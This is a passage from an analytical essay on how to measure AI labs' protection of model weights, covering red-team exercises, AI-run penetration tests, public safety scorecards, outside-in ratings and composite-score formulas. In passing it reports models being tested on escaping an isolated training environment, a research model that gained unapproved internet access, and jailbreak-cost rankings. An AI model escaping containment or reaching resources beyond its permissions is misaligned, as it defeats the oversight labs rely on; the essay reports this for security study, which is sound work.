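Neither scheme reduces the result to a simple score. The ECB stresses that a TIBER-EU test has no "pass or fail" and should show an organisation its strengths and weaknesses. This makes sense because the test depends so much on who carries it out, and banks that needed a high score would have a reason to prefer weak testers and easy scenarios.

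The available totals are hard to turn into a score. A commentator quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* noted that 13 CBEST tests had identified 469 successful tactics, or 36 per test. This shows that skilled testers get far into the systems of banks, which are supposed to be among the better-defended companies. But nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many tactics failed. The total also depends on whether testers count a stolen password and the login that follows as one tactic or two.

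The same commentator called CBEST tests "limited point in time assessments", which is fair. EU law requires significant banks to run a test of this kind at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The ECB treats three years as the normal interval because the tests are expensive. At that pace, a bank would need almost thirty years to run ten tests, and by then the first few results would describe computers it no longer used.

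### Two tests with AI in 2026

In September 2026, researchers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI's ChatGPT systems as part of a bug-hunting programme, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws and usually pays them for what they find. Rao (2026) summarised the case in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* for the news site Semafor, citing the Wall Street Journal.

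The break-in proves that at least one route into OpenAI's systems was open, but it doesn't establish a success rate, because people report the flaws they find and not their failed attempts. The researchers might have succeeded on their second attempt or after thousands of failures by other people. Getting into ChatGPT's systems also isn't the same as reaching the model's weights.

In another case, the result depended on how success was defined. In June 2026, a US official said that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems, some within hours, according to CNA's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official and a senator gave different accounts of whether the model had only found the flaws or had also exploited them.

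That difference could change a success rate enormously. A suspected flaw may turn out to be harmless, or another layer of defence may stop anyone from using it. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* reports that when the company used AI to search its own systems, it reproduced only 19.5% of the findings on running software. If Larkfield's testers had a similar record, about 20 of every 100 flaws they reported would be confirmed, and perhaps fewer would bring an attacker close to the weights. Because the government systems are classified, outsiders can't examine the test to see which account is right.

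In both accounts, the model found something. The official's "within hours" is probably the most important detail, because a CBEST test allows fourteen weeks for the attack.

### Testing that never stops

If an AI can look for flaws in hours, a lab can test its defences every night. OpenAI already did something similar with human testers. Its *Security on the path to AGI* described continuous simulated attacks by the security company SpecterOps on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described automated testing. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out of the isolated environment where the company trains new models.

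These tests check whether a model can escape. They also cover part of what a thief would have to do, because a thief who has reached the weights still needs a way to send them out. But even if OpenAI stopped every escape attempt in these tests, it still wouldn't know how easily an outsider could take over an engineer's account.

The most obvious benefit of continuous testing is that results stay up to date. Suppose a Larkfield engineer misconfigures a server in a way that a test would catch. The mistake will go unnoticed for an average of eighteen months if tests run every three years, and twelve hours if they run every night.

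Automating the attempts may not solve the problem of small samples, because copies of one model share the same blind spots. If 10,000 automated attempts fail, the formula gives a highest plausible success rate of 0.03%, but those attempts may contain little more information than a few dozen. Larkfield could vary the models, instructions and starting points, and it should include its competitors' models. The researchers who broke into OpenAI's systems in September used Claude, not one of OpenAI's own models.

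A fixed AI tester could also make results comparable, much as a fixed list of tools does for safes. Two labs could run the same model with the same instructions and computing budget, starting from the same kind of account. A human red team can't be copied this way. The comparison would be fair only while the test was new, since each lab could later fix only the flaws that model finds.

Labs must also verify and repair the flaws they find. OpenAI mobilised more than 250 people for an urgent search covering over 100 service areas, and identified 37% of the findings as duplicates. Once its AI agents had tested findings on running software, the false-positive rate was only 0.81%, but setting up the test environments delayed the work. Follow-up checks also showed that some repairs engineers had approved were not running on OpenAI's computers. A lab that counts a flaw as fixed when someone approves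 the repair will therefore overstate its progress.

OpenAI argues that defenders have a head start because they can give AI direct access to their code and use stronger models than the open-weight ones available to attackers. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it sells those stronger models, but the point about access to code is sound. The point about stronger models applies less to a lab facing a state, which may have developed or stolen a capable model.

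Continuous monitoring can also measure how quickly a lab responds. On September 20, 2026, a research model at OpenAI gained limited access to the internet. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, that a person began to investigate three minutes later, and that OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. This was not a theft, but two and a half hours is long enough to copy a one-terabyte model at a gigabit a second. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. Like a safe's thirty minutes, that figure has a clear unit, but it doesn't include the time before someone gives the order.

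Human testers still have a role because they can bring ideas that the models lack and test things that a model working alone can't, such as whether a receptionist lets a stranger into the building. In November, OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, an outside security company, would use its models to challenge its defences alongside its own staff.

If a lab tests every night and repairs whatever it finds, the success rate will tend towards zero, and the number of new flaws found each month becomes more informative. Suppose Larkfield's AI tester confirms 40 new flaws in January, 22 in February, 11 in March and 6 in April, with the same computing budget each month. In May the company switches to a stronger model, which confirms 70. The earlier decline showed only that the old model was running out of flaws it could find. Larkfield should expect this to happen often. OpenAI's *Pacing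 model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach "Critical", the top rating for hacking ability in its safety framework.

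## Public scorecards and outside-in ratings

Assessors who check a list of controls from the inside need the lab's permission, and so do red teams. Anyone without it has to rate the lab from what it publishes or from what can be seen of its computers from the internet.

### What a score of 3% meant

AI Lab Watch (2025) was a website on which Zach Stein-Perlman graded seven AI companies from public information. In one category, "Prep for extreme security", his last scores were 5% for Google DeepMind, 3% for Anthropic and 0% for OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek.

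Stein-Perlman measured the labs against a very demanding goal, so these low figures don't mean that their weights were unprotected. He wanted the labs to prepare to protect their weights and code even from top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, and to be ready by the time AI massively speeds up research. This is roughly RAND's SL5, which RAND thought impossible in 2024. A score of 100% would have meant that a lab was fully preparing to stop such an operation in the future, not that its weights were already safe. A lab that could stop every criminal gang but had no plans for stopping a leading state could have scored close to zero.

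Each category contained several criteria, which were actions that a company could take. Stein-Perlman scored the criteria, combined them into a percentage for the category, and combined the categories into an overall score. These were the weights in July 2025, with Anthropic's scores:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic's score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% |
| Preventing AI from scheming against its developer | 21% | 3% |
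| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 35% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% |
| **Overall** | **100%** | **27%** |

Security contributed less than half a point to Anthropic's overall score of 27%. A security score of 100% would have raised the total to 39%. The overall score was therefore almost useless for judging how well Anthropic protected its weights. Google DeepMind scored higher than Anthropic on security but came second overall, with 21%.

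Stein-Perlman weighted each category by both its importance for safety and how much his criteria could reveal about it. This is reasonable for a scorecard built from public information, since there is little point in giving a large weight to something nobody can see. But it makes the weights hard to interpret. Security's 12% could mean that he thought it was only moderately important, or vital but hard to learn much about from outside.

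In the LessWrong post *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site then had so many numbers, he replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than any existing substitute. One of the site's designers added that the numbers helped people find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose. Another reader thought it was silly to base a score on guesswork, and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean.

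OpenAI's score for boosting safety research in July 2025 was 37%. This meant it had earned 37% of the credit that Stein-Perlman would have given a company that did everything he wanted in that category. It didn't mean that OpenAI had done 37% of the research the world needed, or that a company with 74% would have been twice as helpful. The score was most informative when compared with other companies' scores in that category, such as Anthropic's 68% and xAI's 0%. Those gaps are large enough that another rater would probably find them too.

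The gaps were smaller in the security row, where all seven scores were between 0% and 5% and Google DeepMind led Anthropic by two percentage points. The site described the scores as "largely judgment calls" and included the note "I endorse the words more than the numbers". For security, the most useful words were the description of the goal, because readers could not tell what a score of 3% meant without it.

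Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so the 3% reflects how Anthropic looked from outside about fifteen months ago. The company has since replaced the safety policy it had then.

### Marks for written commitments

SaferAI, a nonprofit, has graded companies on narrower evidence, their published safety frameworks. These are policies, such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, that set out how a company will manage catastrophic risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The latest version of the study dates from March 2026.

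The researchers gave each company 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject, and 50% means it covers the subject moderately well but leaves important gaps. They took weighted averages within four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Each area counts for a quarter of the total. For some criteria, they used the higher of two scores because a company could reach the same goal in either of two ways.

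Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 51% if, for each criterion, it copied the best provision found in any of the twelve frameworks. The median score is about a third of that. Scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose a standard that they knew no company met.

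Two groups of criteria, thresholds and measures, concern "containment", which includes protecting model weights from theft. For thresholds, the framework should state how secure the weights must be when a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. Half the marks are for stating this in words and half for stating it as a quantity. For measures, the company should describe precisely in the framework what it will do, show that this is enough to meet the threshold, and have outsiders verify it. According to the published weightings, thresholds make up 1.7% of a company's overall score and measures 4.4%, so containment accounts for about 6% of the total.

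The table sets these scores beside the final security scores from AI Lab Watch for the six companies that both projects graded.

| Company | AI Lab Watch: preparing for extreme security | SaferAI: containment thresholds | SaferAI: containment measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 5% | 63% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 3% | 30% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 5% | 40% |
| Meta | 0% | 38% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 25% | 49% |
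| xAI | 0% | 13% | 0% |

Microsoft has the best score of the six for measures and a zero for extreme security. Both scores can be right, because a company can describe its present controls in detail without preparing to stop a leading state. But a journalist could use these percentages to call Microsoft either the best or the worst of the six at security.

The study's requirement for a quantity is the part most relevant to a security percentage, and only Google DeepMind and Anthropic scored above zero on it, with 50% and 10%. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 50% mainly because its framework refers to RAND's security levels and ties them to capability levels. That seems generous, since RAND's levels are ordinal and come with no probabilities. A quantitative threshold would be something like a 95% chance of withstanding a $10 million operation for a year, and none of the twelve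 frameworks contains one.

It was easier to score well on a verbal threshold. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, earned 90% for its threshold, which says it should be "highly unlikely" that even a state-sponsored group could obtain the weights. This is an ambitious goal, but G42 could write it down without having to meet it. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, as the study discloses.

Amazon had the highest score for measures, 74%. Its framework has nearly three pages on security, names specific encryption standards and describes using formal methods, or mathematical proofs, to check that some of its protections behave as intended. xAI scored 0% because it wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Naver, a South Korean company, also scored 0%.

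xAI may still have good security, and Amazon's may be worse than its description. Stelling and colleagues graded what the companies had written and could not see what they had done. They warn that a company with strong defences and a short document can score below one with weak defences and a long document. They also checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was any good. And companies don't always do what they have written. xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally reports a model's test results, although its framework promised to share such results.

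Larkfield could raise its score for measures from 0% to 74% in an afternoon, and its overall score by about three points, by replacing a sentence like xAI's with three pages like Amazon's. This would not stop the engineer who can copy the weights without anyone else's help.

Written commitments have some value as evidence. Staff, customers and regulators can hold a company to a precise promise it has published. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, which would lower their SaferAI scores without making their model weights easier to steal.

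SaferAI's scores are unusually easy to check. Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, more than 100,000 words in total, so a reader who thinks a 50% was too generous can look up the passage behind it. A reader also has to check which version of a policy the researchers graded. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its policy, and the company published a new version in February 2026, after the researchers had finished grading.

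### Scores that leave out theft

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses letter grades instead of percentages. The institute, a nonprofit, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. It asked seven outside experts to grade the companies in the areas they knew best. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

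Each letter grade still stands for a number, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F. The institute averages the experts' grades within each area and then averages the six areas. Anthropic's result was 2.66, just short of the 2.7 it needed for a B−. The average doesn't show how much the experts agreed, since two Cs give 2.0 and so do an A and an F. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell these cases apart.

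Security counts toward the grade through one indicator, "Risk Treatment", in the safety frameworks area. The institute took the indicators in this area from SaferAI but had its own experts score them. Risk Treatment combines containment with safeguards against misuse, evidence that the model is safe, and monitoring. Containment would account for 1.4% of the overall grade if the area's four indicators had equal weights and containment made up a third of Risk Treatment. A lab that improved from an F to an A+ on containment alone would then gain 0.06 points. But the experts could choose their own weights, so the true share could be larger or smaller, and nobody outside the panel can calculate it.

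The Future of Life Institute writes in the report's limitations section that it cannot assess companies' cybersecurity investments to protect model weights, because companies rarely disclose them. Readers could easily miss that if they see only the web page, where the institute introduces the index as a rating of "key safety and security domains". Anthropic's C+ reflects many other things, including its whistleblowing policy and its work for the military, so someone who wants to know whether a thief could get the weights should ignore it.

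FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, uses "security" in a different sense, to mean how well a model resists jailbreaking, or getting past the safeguards that stop it from helping with dangerous requests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them. The testers looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking. They spent $58 to find one that worked on xAI's Grok 4.5 in every field they tested. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using their tools would need more than $14,000.

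This leaderboard has little to do with theft, so a lab could rank first and still have its weights stolen. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it until it stops refusing.

As a measurement, though, the leaderboard has much of what a security percentage lacks. Its unit is the dollar, the testers defined success in advance, and they attacked all four models under the same conditions. FAR.AI also describes the result as a floor, because a more skilled attacker could find other ways in. Its testers could run these attacks because anyone can buy access to a model and send it hundreds of thousands of requests. They would need a lab's permission to test its internal network in the same way.

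### Signs visible on the internet

Companies such as BitSight sell security ratings based on what anyone can observe on the internet, rather than on what an organisation writes about itself. They look for signs of trouble, such as outdated software on a public server or a stream of spam from an office computer, and combine them into a score that resembles a credit rating. BitSight's scale runs from 250 to 900. The rated organisation doesn't have to cooperate, and may not know about the rating.

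*Cloudy With a Chance of Breach*, a talk for network operators by Karir, Liu and colleagues, lists several kinds of customer for outside-in ratings: insurers that need the probability of a breach to set premiums, companies that worry about their business partners, and government officials responsible for critical infrastructure. Only some of an organisation's technology is visible from outside, so raters have to use that part as a clue to the rest of the organisation's security.

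The same group tested how good a clue it was by trying to predict which organisations would suffer a security incident. *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) used 258 features of organisations' networks, collected without the organisations' help. Some features were signs of poor management, such as mistakes in the settings that direct internet traffic, or certificates that a browser wouldn't trust. Others measured the spam, fake login pages and hostile scanning coming from an organisation's own network, often a sign that somebody has already taken over one of its computers. The researchers trained a program on these features and tested it against more than 1,000 reported incidents from mid-2013 to the end of 2014. Two of them also worked for QuadMetrics, a security ratings company, so they had an interest in a good result.

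According to a summary in *Tiresias* (2019), a later paper on predicting attacks, the program flagged 90% of the organisations that went on to have an incident and only 10% of those that didn't. Its overall accuracy was 90%.

Someone writing a sales brochure could easily turn that figure into "90% secure." To see what it would mean for an insurer, suppose the insurer has 10,000 customers, 1% of whom will have an incident in the coming year. The program flags 90 of those 100 customers, but it also flags 10% of the other 9,900, which is 990 false alarms.

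| | Incident | No incident | Share with an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 0.1% |

The flag would be useful to the insurer, because a flagged customer is about 75 times as likely to have an incident as an unflagged one. The insurer could profitably charge flagged customers more even if most of them never made a claim. But eleven out of twelve flagged customers would go the year without an incident, so the flag is weak evidence that any particular one is about to have one. Accuracy is also a poor summary here, because a program that always predicted "no incident" would be 99% accurate without identifying any of the customers who went on to have one.

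Later results have been worse. *Tiresias* also describes a follow-up study that used only the intensity, duration and frequency of hostile traffic coming from a network. The method identified 62% of the organisations that had incidents and wrongly flagged 20% of the others. With the same 10,000 customers, only 3% of those flagged would have an incident.

*Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models* (Fesenko, Harel and colleagues, October 2026) rebuilt the network features of the 2015 study and tested them on more than 15,700 incidents, mostly looking 30 days ahead. It used a different measure of success: how often the program gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen organisation that will have an incident than to a randomly chosen one that won't. Guessing would score 50%, and the rebuilt features scored 77.5%. The error rates from 2015 imply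 at least about 90% on this measure, and those of the follow-up study imply roughly 71% or more. The three tests covered different incidents and periods, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but the original 90% now looks like the optimistic end of the range.

Fesenko and colleagues suspected that network features miss attackers' motives, so they had a language model process news articles and podcast transcripts about organisations, their industries and their countries. Predictions based on the news alone were right 71.4% of the time, and those based on both news and network features were right 81.3% of the time. This fits Julisch's equation, in which expected loss depends on malice as well as vulnerability. News of a diplomatic crisis is a clue to malice, which network features such as an expired certificate don't provide. Adding news to the network features improved accuracy by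 four percentage points, which is useful but modest. News was most helpful for predicting incidents such as attacks motivated by protest, whereas spies usually keep their plans secret.

All these tests depend on incidents that somebody noticed and reported. Fesenko and colleagues counted an incident only if a report of it appeared within the forecast period, and they had to correct the dates of almost 30% of the records. Unrecorded incidents are a bigger problem. *STRisk* (2024), a paper on the risk of hacking, cites a study in which organisations that invested more in IT security had a higher risk of a data breach. Security spending is very unlikely to attract attackers. Large companies have more to steal and also spend more, companies often raise their security budgets after a breach, and better monitoring finds breaches that would otherwise go unnoticed. If better monitoring explains even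 part of the result, a program trained on recorded breaches will learn to give good marks to some organisations that failed to notice their breaches.

### From thousands of companies to a few labs

This method would be hard to apply to AI labs because it depends on data about past incidents. The 2015 study had more than 1,000 incidents and the 2026 study more than 15,700, but nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of a model's weights by the end of 2025. Raters could train a program to predict ransomware and leaks of customer records, then use it to estimate the risk of weight theft, but that assumes that the same weaknesses lead to weight theft.

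Even a rating that works well across the whole economy may not separate the labs from one another. Height predicts who could play professional basketball much better than it predicts who is best among the professionals, because nearly all of them are tall. A misconfigured server helps to distinguish a neglected company from a well-run one, but frontier labs have large security teams and can easily keep their public servers properly configured. They will probably all get good ratings, and the remaining differences may be mostly noise.

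The attackers differ as well. A criminal gang that scans the internet for easy victims looks at much the same signs as a ratings company, so it makes sense that the ratings predict its attacks. The ratings are much worse at predicting attacks by an intelligence service that has already chosen its target.

A better rating might barely reduce a lab's total risk. Suppose Larkfield has a 1% chance of losing its weights in a year to criminals who exploit visible flaws, and a separate 15% chance of losing them to an intelligence service by other routes. The total is 15.9%. If Larkfield improves its rating by fixing visible flaws, and this halves the risk from criminals, the total falls to 15.4%. The rating could reflect the risk from criminals very accurately and still exclude almost all of the total risk. For a shop or a dentist's office, which no intelligence service has any reason to single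 out, criminals who exploit visible flaws may account for nearly all of the risk.

Many of the controls that would stop the intelligence service can't be seen from outside the lab. An internet scan can't show whether two people must approve access to the weights, whether the lab checks its staff for foreign ties, or whether an engineer has accepted a bribe. A network with no outside connection, which the SL5 standard recommends, can't appear in the scan. Much of what does appear may belong to the cloud companies that labs rent computers from. An inspector with access to the building could check many of these things.

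Ratings also become less reliable once companies have a reason to improve them. Fesenko and colleagues explain that a misconfiguration predicts breaches because it suggests that nobody is looking after the network, even if it isn't a vulnerability itself. If Larkfield's insurer sets premiums by the rating, Larkfield can hire someone to fix whatever the rating company looks at. Its certificates will then be in order, but they will no longer be evidence about the parts of the network that the rating company can't see.

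Outside-in ratings are more useful to a lab for judging its suppliers. Suppliers are often ordinary companies with weaknesses like those of the organisations in these studies, and a lab may have too many to inspect. Suppose Larkfield has 500 suppliers, five of which will have an incident in the coming year. With the error rates from 2015, the program would flag about 54 suppliers, including four or five of the five. With the error rates from the follow-up study, it would flag about 102, including three of the five. Larkfield could inspect the flagged suppliers first. It should also inspect the few that could reach the weights, whatever their ratings, because an intelligence service would look for those suppliers too.

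## What is lost when the parts are added up

Levels, checklists, red-team tests and ratings each measure part of Larkfield's security, so anyone who wants a single percentage has to combine them into a composite score. That score depends on the formula as well as the measurements, so the same measurements can produce 80% under one formula and 0% under another.

### Average, minimum or product

Suppose an assessor scores Larkfield from 0 to 100 in five areas: software, networks, staff, buildings and suppliers. The assessor could average the scores, take the lowest, or treat them as fractions and multiply them. The table shows the results for four possible sets of scores.

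| Scores in the five areas | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 80 | 80 | 33 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 95, 95, 95, 95, 20 | 80 | 20 | 16 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 80 | 96 | 80 | 80 |

The first three sets of scores all average 80, even though the lab in the second row has no protection in one area. The minimum reveals that gap but leaves out every other score, so the lab in the last row gets no credit for its four perfect ones.

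If each score is the chance that attacks in that area will fail, and the areas are independent, the product is the chance that all the attacks fail. The product has no particular meaning when the scores are shares of controls in place. The product also depends on how finely the assessor divides the lab. Splitting suppliers into hardware and software suppliers, each scored 80, lowers the product in the first row from 33 to 26 but leaves the average and the minimum at 80.

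The geometric mean avoids that problem by taking a root of the product, such as the fifth root for five areas. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for people who design national rankings, compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 with one that scores 6 on all four measures. Both average 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. The geometric mean also rises more when a weak area improves. Raising one of the first country's 1s to a 2 increases its result by 19%, while raising one of the second country's 6s to a 7 increases its result by only 4%.

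Taking the minimum makes sense only if all the areas are scored on the same scale. A 40 for buildings isn't necessarily worse than a 50 for suppliers if the two scores come from different checklists. RAND's attacker classes could provide a common scale. They are only ranked, but a ranking is enough to find the lowest.

### When one part makes up for another

The right formula depends on how the parts work together. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian distinguishes three cases, using a city's defences as an example. If the strength of the wall depends on how much work all the builders put in, their efforts add up. If attackers can climb over the lowest point of the wall, only that point matters. If the city has several walls, one inside another, only the highest may matter.

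Larkfield has examples of all three. When several engineers search the same code for flaws, their efforts add up, because the company can repair a flaw no matter who found it. When 2,000 employees each have a password that opens the research network, the most careless employee determines how safe the network is. If the weights are on a network with no outside connection, the quality of the company's firewall makes little difference to an attack on that network over the internet.

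Varian studied people's incentives rather than security scores, but his results help explain why some parts are weak. When security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the person with the most to gain relative to the cost does the work and the others rely on it. When it depends on the weakest link, the person with the least to gain sets the level for everybody. A small supplier with a login to Larkfield's systems may be in that position, since it would lose much less than Larkfield if someone stole the weights.

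Varian also found that adding people makes a system more reliable when reliability depends on their total effort, and less reliable when it depends on the weakest link. If Larkfield hires another thousand engineers, it may find more flaws in its code but also be more likely to employ someone who will take a bribe. For weakest-link systems, he concluded that the law should set a standard of care and make whoever falls short pay for the damage. A scoring scheme can do something similar by setting a minimum score for each area.

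A lab can be more secure than its weakest part, because not every part is a link in a chain. Hoepman's *The Weakest Link Fallacy* gives the example of a house with locks and a burglar alarm. A burglar who breaks the weakest lock still has to deal with the alarm, so the house is more secure than that lock.

One defence can make up for another only if the thief has to get past both. Larkfield's limit on outgoing data partly makes up for a weak password, because an intruder who guesses the password still has to send a terabyte out of the building. The limit doesn't stop an engineer who leaves with the weights on a disk. To combine the scores properly, the assessor would have to list the routes to the weights, work out how the defences along each one combine, and find the least protected route. Scores for "software" and "staff" don't contain that information, because a route can pass through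 both areas or neither.

### How weights decide a ranking

Ashdown is an imaginary rival of Larkfield. An assessor gives Larkfield 90 for software and 50 for staff, and gives Ashdown 60 and 75. Which company is ahead depends on the formula:

| Formula | Larkfield | Ashdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 70 | 67.5 |
| Average, staff counts double | 63.3 | 70 |
| Minimum | 50 | 60 |
| Product | 45 | 45 |

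A small change in the weights would reverse the ranking. Ashdown moves ahead if staff counts for more than about 54.5% of the total. Two reasonable people could easily disagree by that much, and no experiment has shown which of them is right.

The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements", even when they come from a statistical method. Equal weights are a judgement too, and can disguise a lack of evidence about what matters. Weighting each control equally can also give some areas of security much more weight than others. If every control in the SL5 standard counts the same, systems and communications get 26% of the total because they have 11 of the 43 controls, while access control gets 9%. Two-person approval for operations on the model weights gets 2.3%, without anyone having to decide that it matters so little.

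The weights in an average also determine how much a gain in one score offsets a fall in another. If staff counts twice as much as software, Larkfield can make up for a ten-point fall in its staff score with a twenty-point rise in its software score. The assessor may have meant only that staff matters more, not that enough antivirus software could compensate for a failure to vet employees. Overlapping measures can also distort the average. A scorecard that includes both "share of staff trained to spot fake login pages" and "share of staff who pass a fake login test" may count much the same thing twice. The OECD advises checking for such correlations but warns against automatically removing one measure, since two correlated measures can still describe different things.

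The handbook recommends testing how much a composite score depends on choices like these. The designers can recalculate it many times while they:

- leave out one measure at a time
- vary the data within their margin of error
- fill gaps in the data in different ways
- convert the measures to a common scale in different ways
- change the method of choosing weights
- vary the weights within a plausible range
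- switch from an average to another formula

Suppose the assessor lets the weight on staff vary between one third and two thirds, with every value equally likely. Larkfield's score then ranges from 63 to 77 and Ashdown's from 65 to 70, and Larkfield comes first in 64% of the calculations. A fair summary would be that Larkfield is slightly more likely to be ahead, mostly because of its software. That is much less certain than the ranking implied by single scores of 70 and 67.5, and the assessor has varied only one of the choices on the list.

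A ranking can also pass all these tests and still be wrong. If the scorecard omits suppliers, changing the existing weights will not reveal that one lab's suppliers are much less secure. The OECD accepts that robustness isn't enough and says that a sound account of what the score should measure matters most.

### Arithmetic on rough ratings

Larkfield's assessor at least started with numbers. Many security scores are calculated from categories such as "low" and "high", which somebody has converted into numbers for use in a formula.

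The best-known example is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. In version 3, an analyst answers eight multiple-choice questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over the internet and how much confidential data it exposes. A complicated equation turns each of the 2,592 possible sets of answers into a score.

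*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) describes how members of the committee that maintains CVSS arrived at the equation. They sorted some real flaws into five levels of severity, chose a range of scores for each level, and devised an equation that put most of the flaws into the right range. The scores therefore started as an ordering by experts, so a flaw that scores 8 is not necessarily twice as bad as one that scores 4.

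Critics have attacked both the equation and its use. *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* argues that the formula lacks a justification and that its scores do not correlate with the flaws attackers exploit. According to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute argued that too many organisations treat the basic score, which describes the flaw, as a measure of their own risk.

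Mell and colleagues answered part of this criticism. Twelve committee members compared 66 types of flaw, which account for 90% of the flaws in the US government's database. The equation's scores differed from a set of scores that fully matched the members' combined judgement by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. The equation therefore does what its designers intended, even though it looks odd. But the study relied on the committee's own members and didn't test whether their opinions predict attacks.

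Even if every CVSS score is sensible, adding them up gives misleading results. Suppose Larkfield has ten flaws that score 4 and one that scores 9.8, for a total of 49.8. Repairing five of the minor flaws cuts the total by 20, about twice as much as repairing the severe one. If Larkfield reports the average instead, repairing those five flaws makes its security look worse, because the average rises from 4.5 to 5.0.

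Risk matrices have a similar problem. These grids have likelihood along one side and impact along the other, and each cell has a rating, often in traffic-light colours. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) credits the risk analyst Anthony Cox with starting the opposition to them. Cox showed that a matrix can do worse than ranking risks at random.

The trouble arises when the more harmful events are the less likely ones, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains in discussing Cox's proof. Suppose Larkfield's matrix counts any likelihood above 50% and any loss above $500 million as high. It rates a risk as "high" if both are high, "medium" if one is, and "low" if neither is.

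| Event | Likelihood | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware on office computers | 70% | $50 million | Medium | $35 million |
| Leak of customers' data | 40% | $350 million | Low | $140 million |
| Theft of the weights | 10% | $650 million | Medium | $65 million |

The matrix ranks the leak last, although its expected loss is the largest. Drawing lots would have given Larkfield a one in three chance of prioritizing the leak, while the matrix gives it none. Security often has this pattern of frequent minor attacks and rare disasters. Multiplying numbered categories doesn't help much, because a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 1 give the same result as a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5. Daily spam could therefore tie with the theft of a frontier model.

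Defenders of these methods reply that people have to set priorities with whatever information they have. Matrices are easy to understand, and a team can fill one in during a meeting, even with hardly any data. In the 2019 mailing-list thread *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, one subscriber conceded that some inputs are subjective but blamed the users. The subscriber argued that a CVSS score is only one element of an organisation's risk, and that treating it as the whole risk is a basic mistake in managing flaws.

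Using rough scores to sort a queue is defensible. If Larkfield has 3,000 unrepaired flaws and can fix 100 a week, it needs some order, and ranking them by experts' judgement of severity is a better starting point than picking arbitrarily. The staff can also move a flaw up the list when they learn that attackers are using it. Attaching real quantities to the categories helps too. Britain's National Risk Register has done this for likelihood, with each category covering probabilities five times as high as the one below.

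The defence is weaker for a published total. Staff who sort a queue can see each flaw and correct a silly ranking, but a parliamentary committee that receives only the total can't.

### What a score for the weights leaves out

A score can also mislead by omitting what nobody tried to measure. For example, a lab might protect its weights perfectly and still lose most of what makes them valuable.

A rival could steal the lab's algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind its models. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival who obtained two years of a lab's insights could train an equally good model with about an eighth of the computing power. This assumes the rival could use all of them, which is optimistic, but even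 half the benefit would be worth a lot of money.

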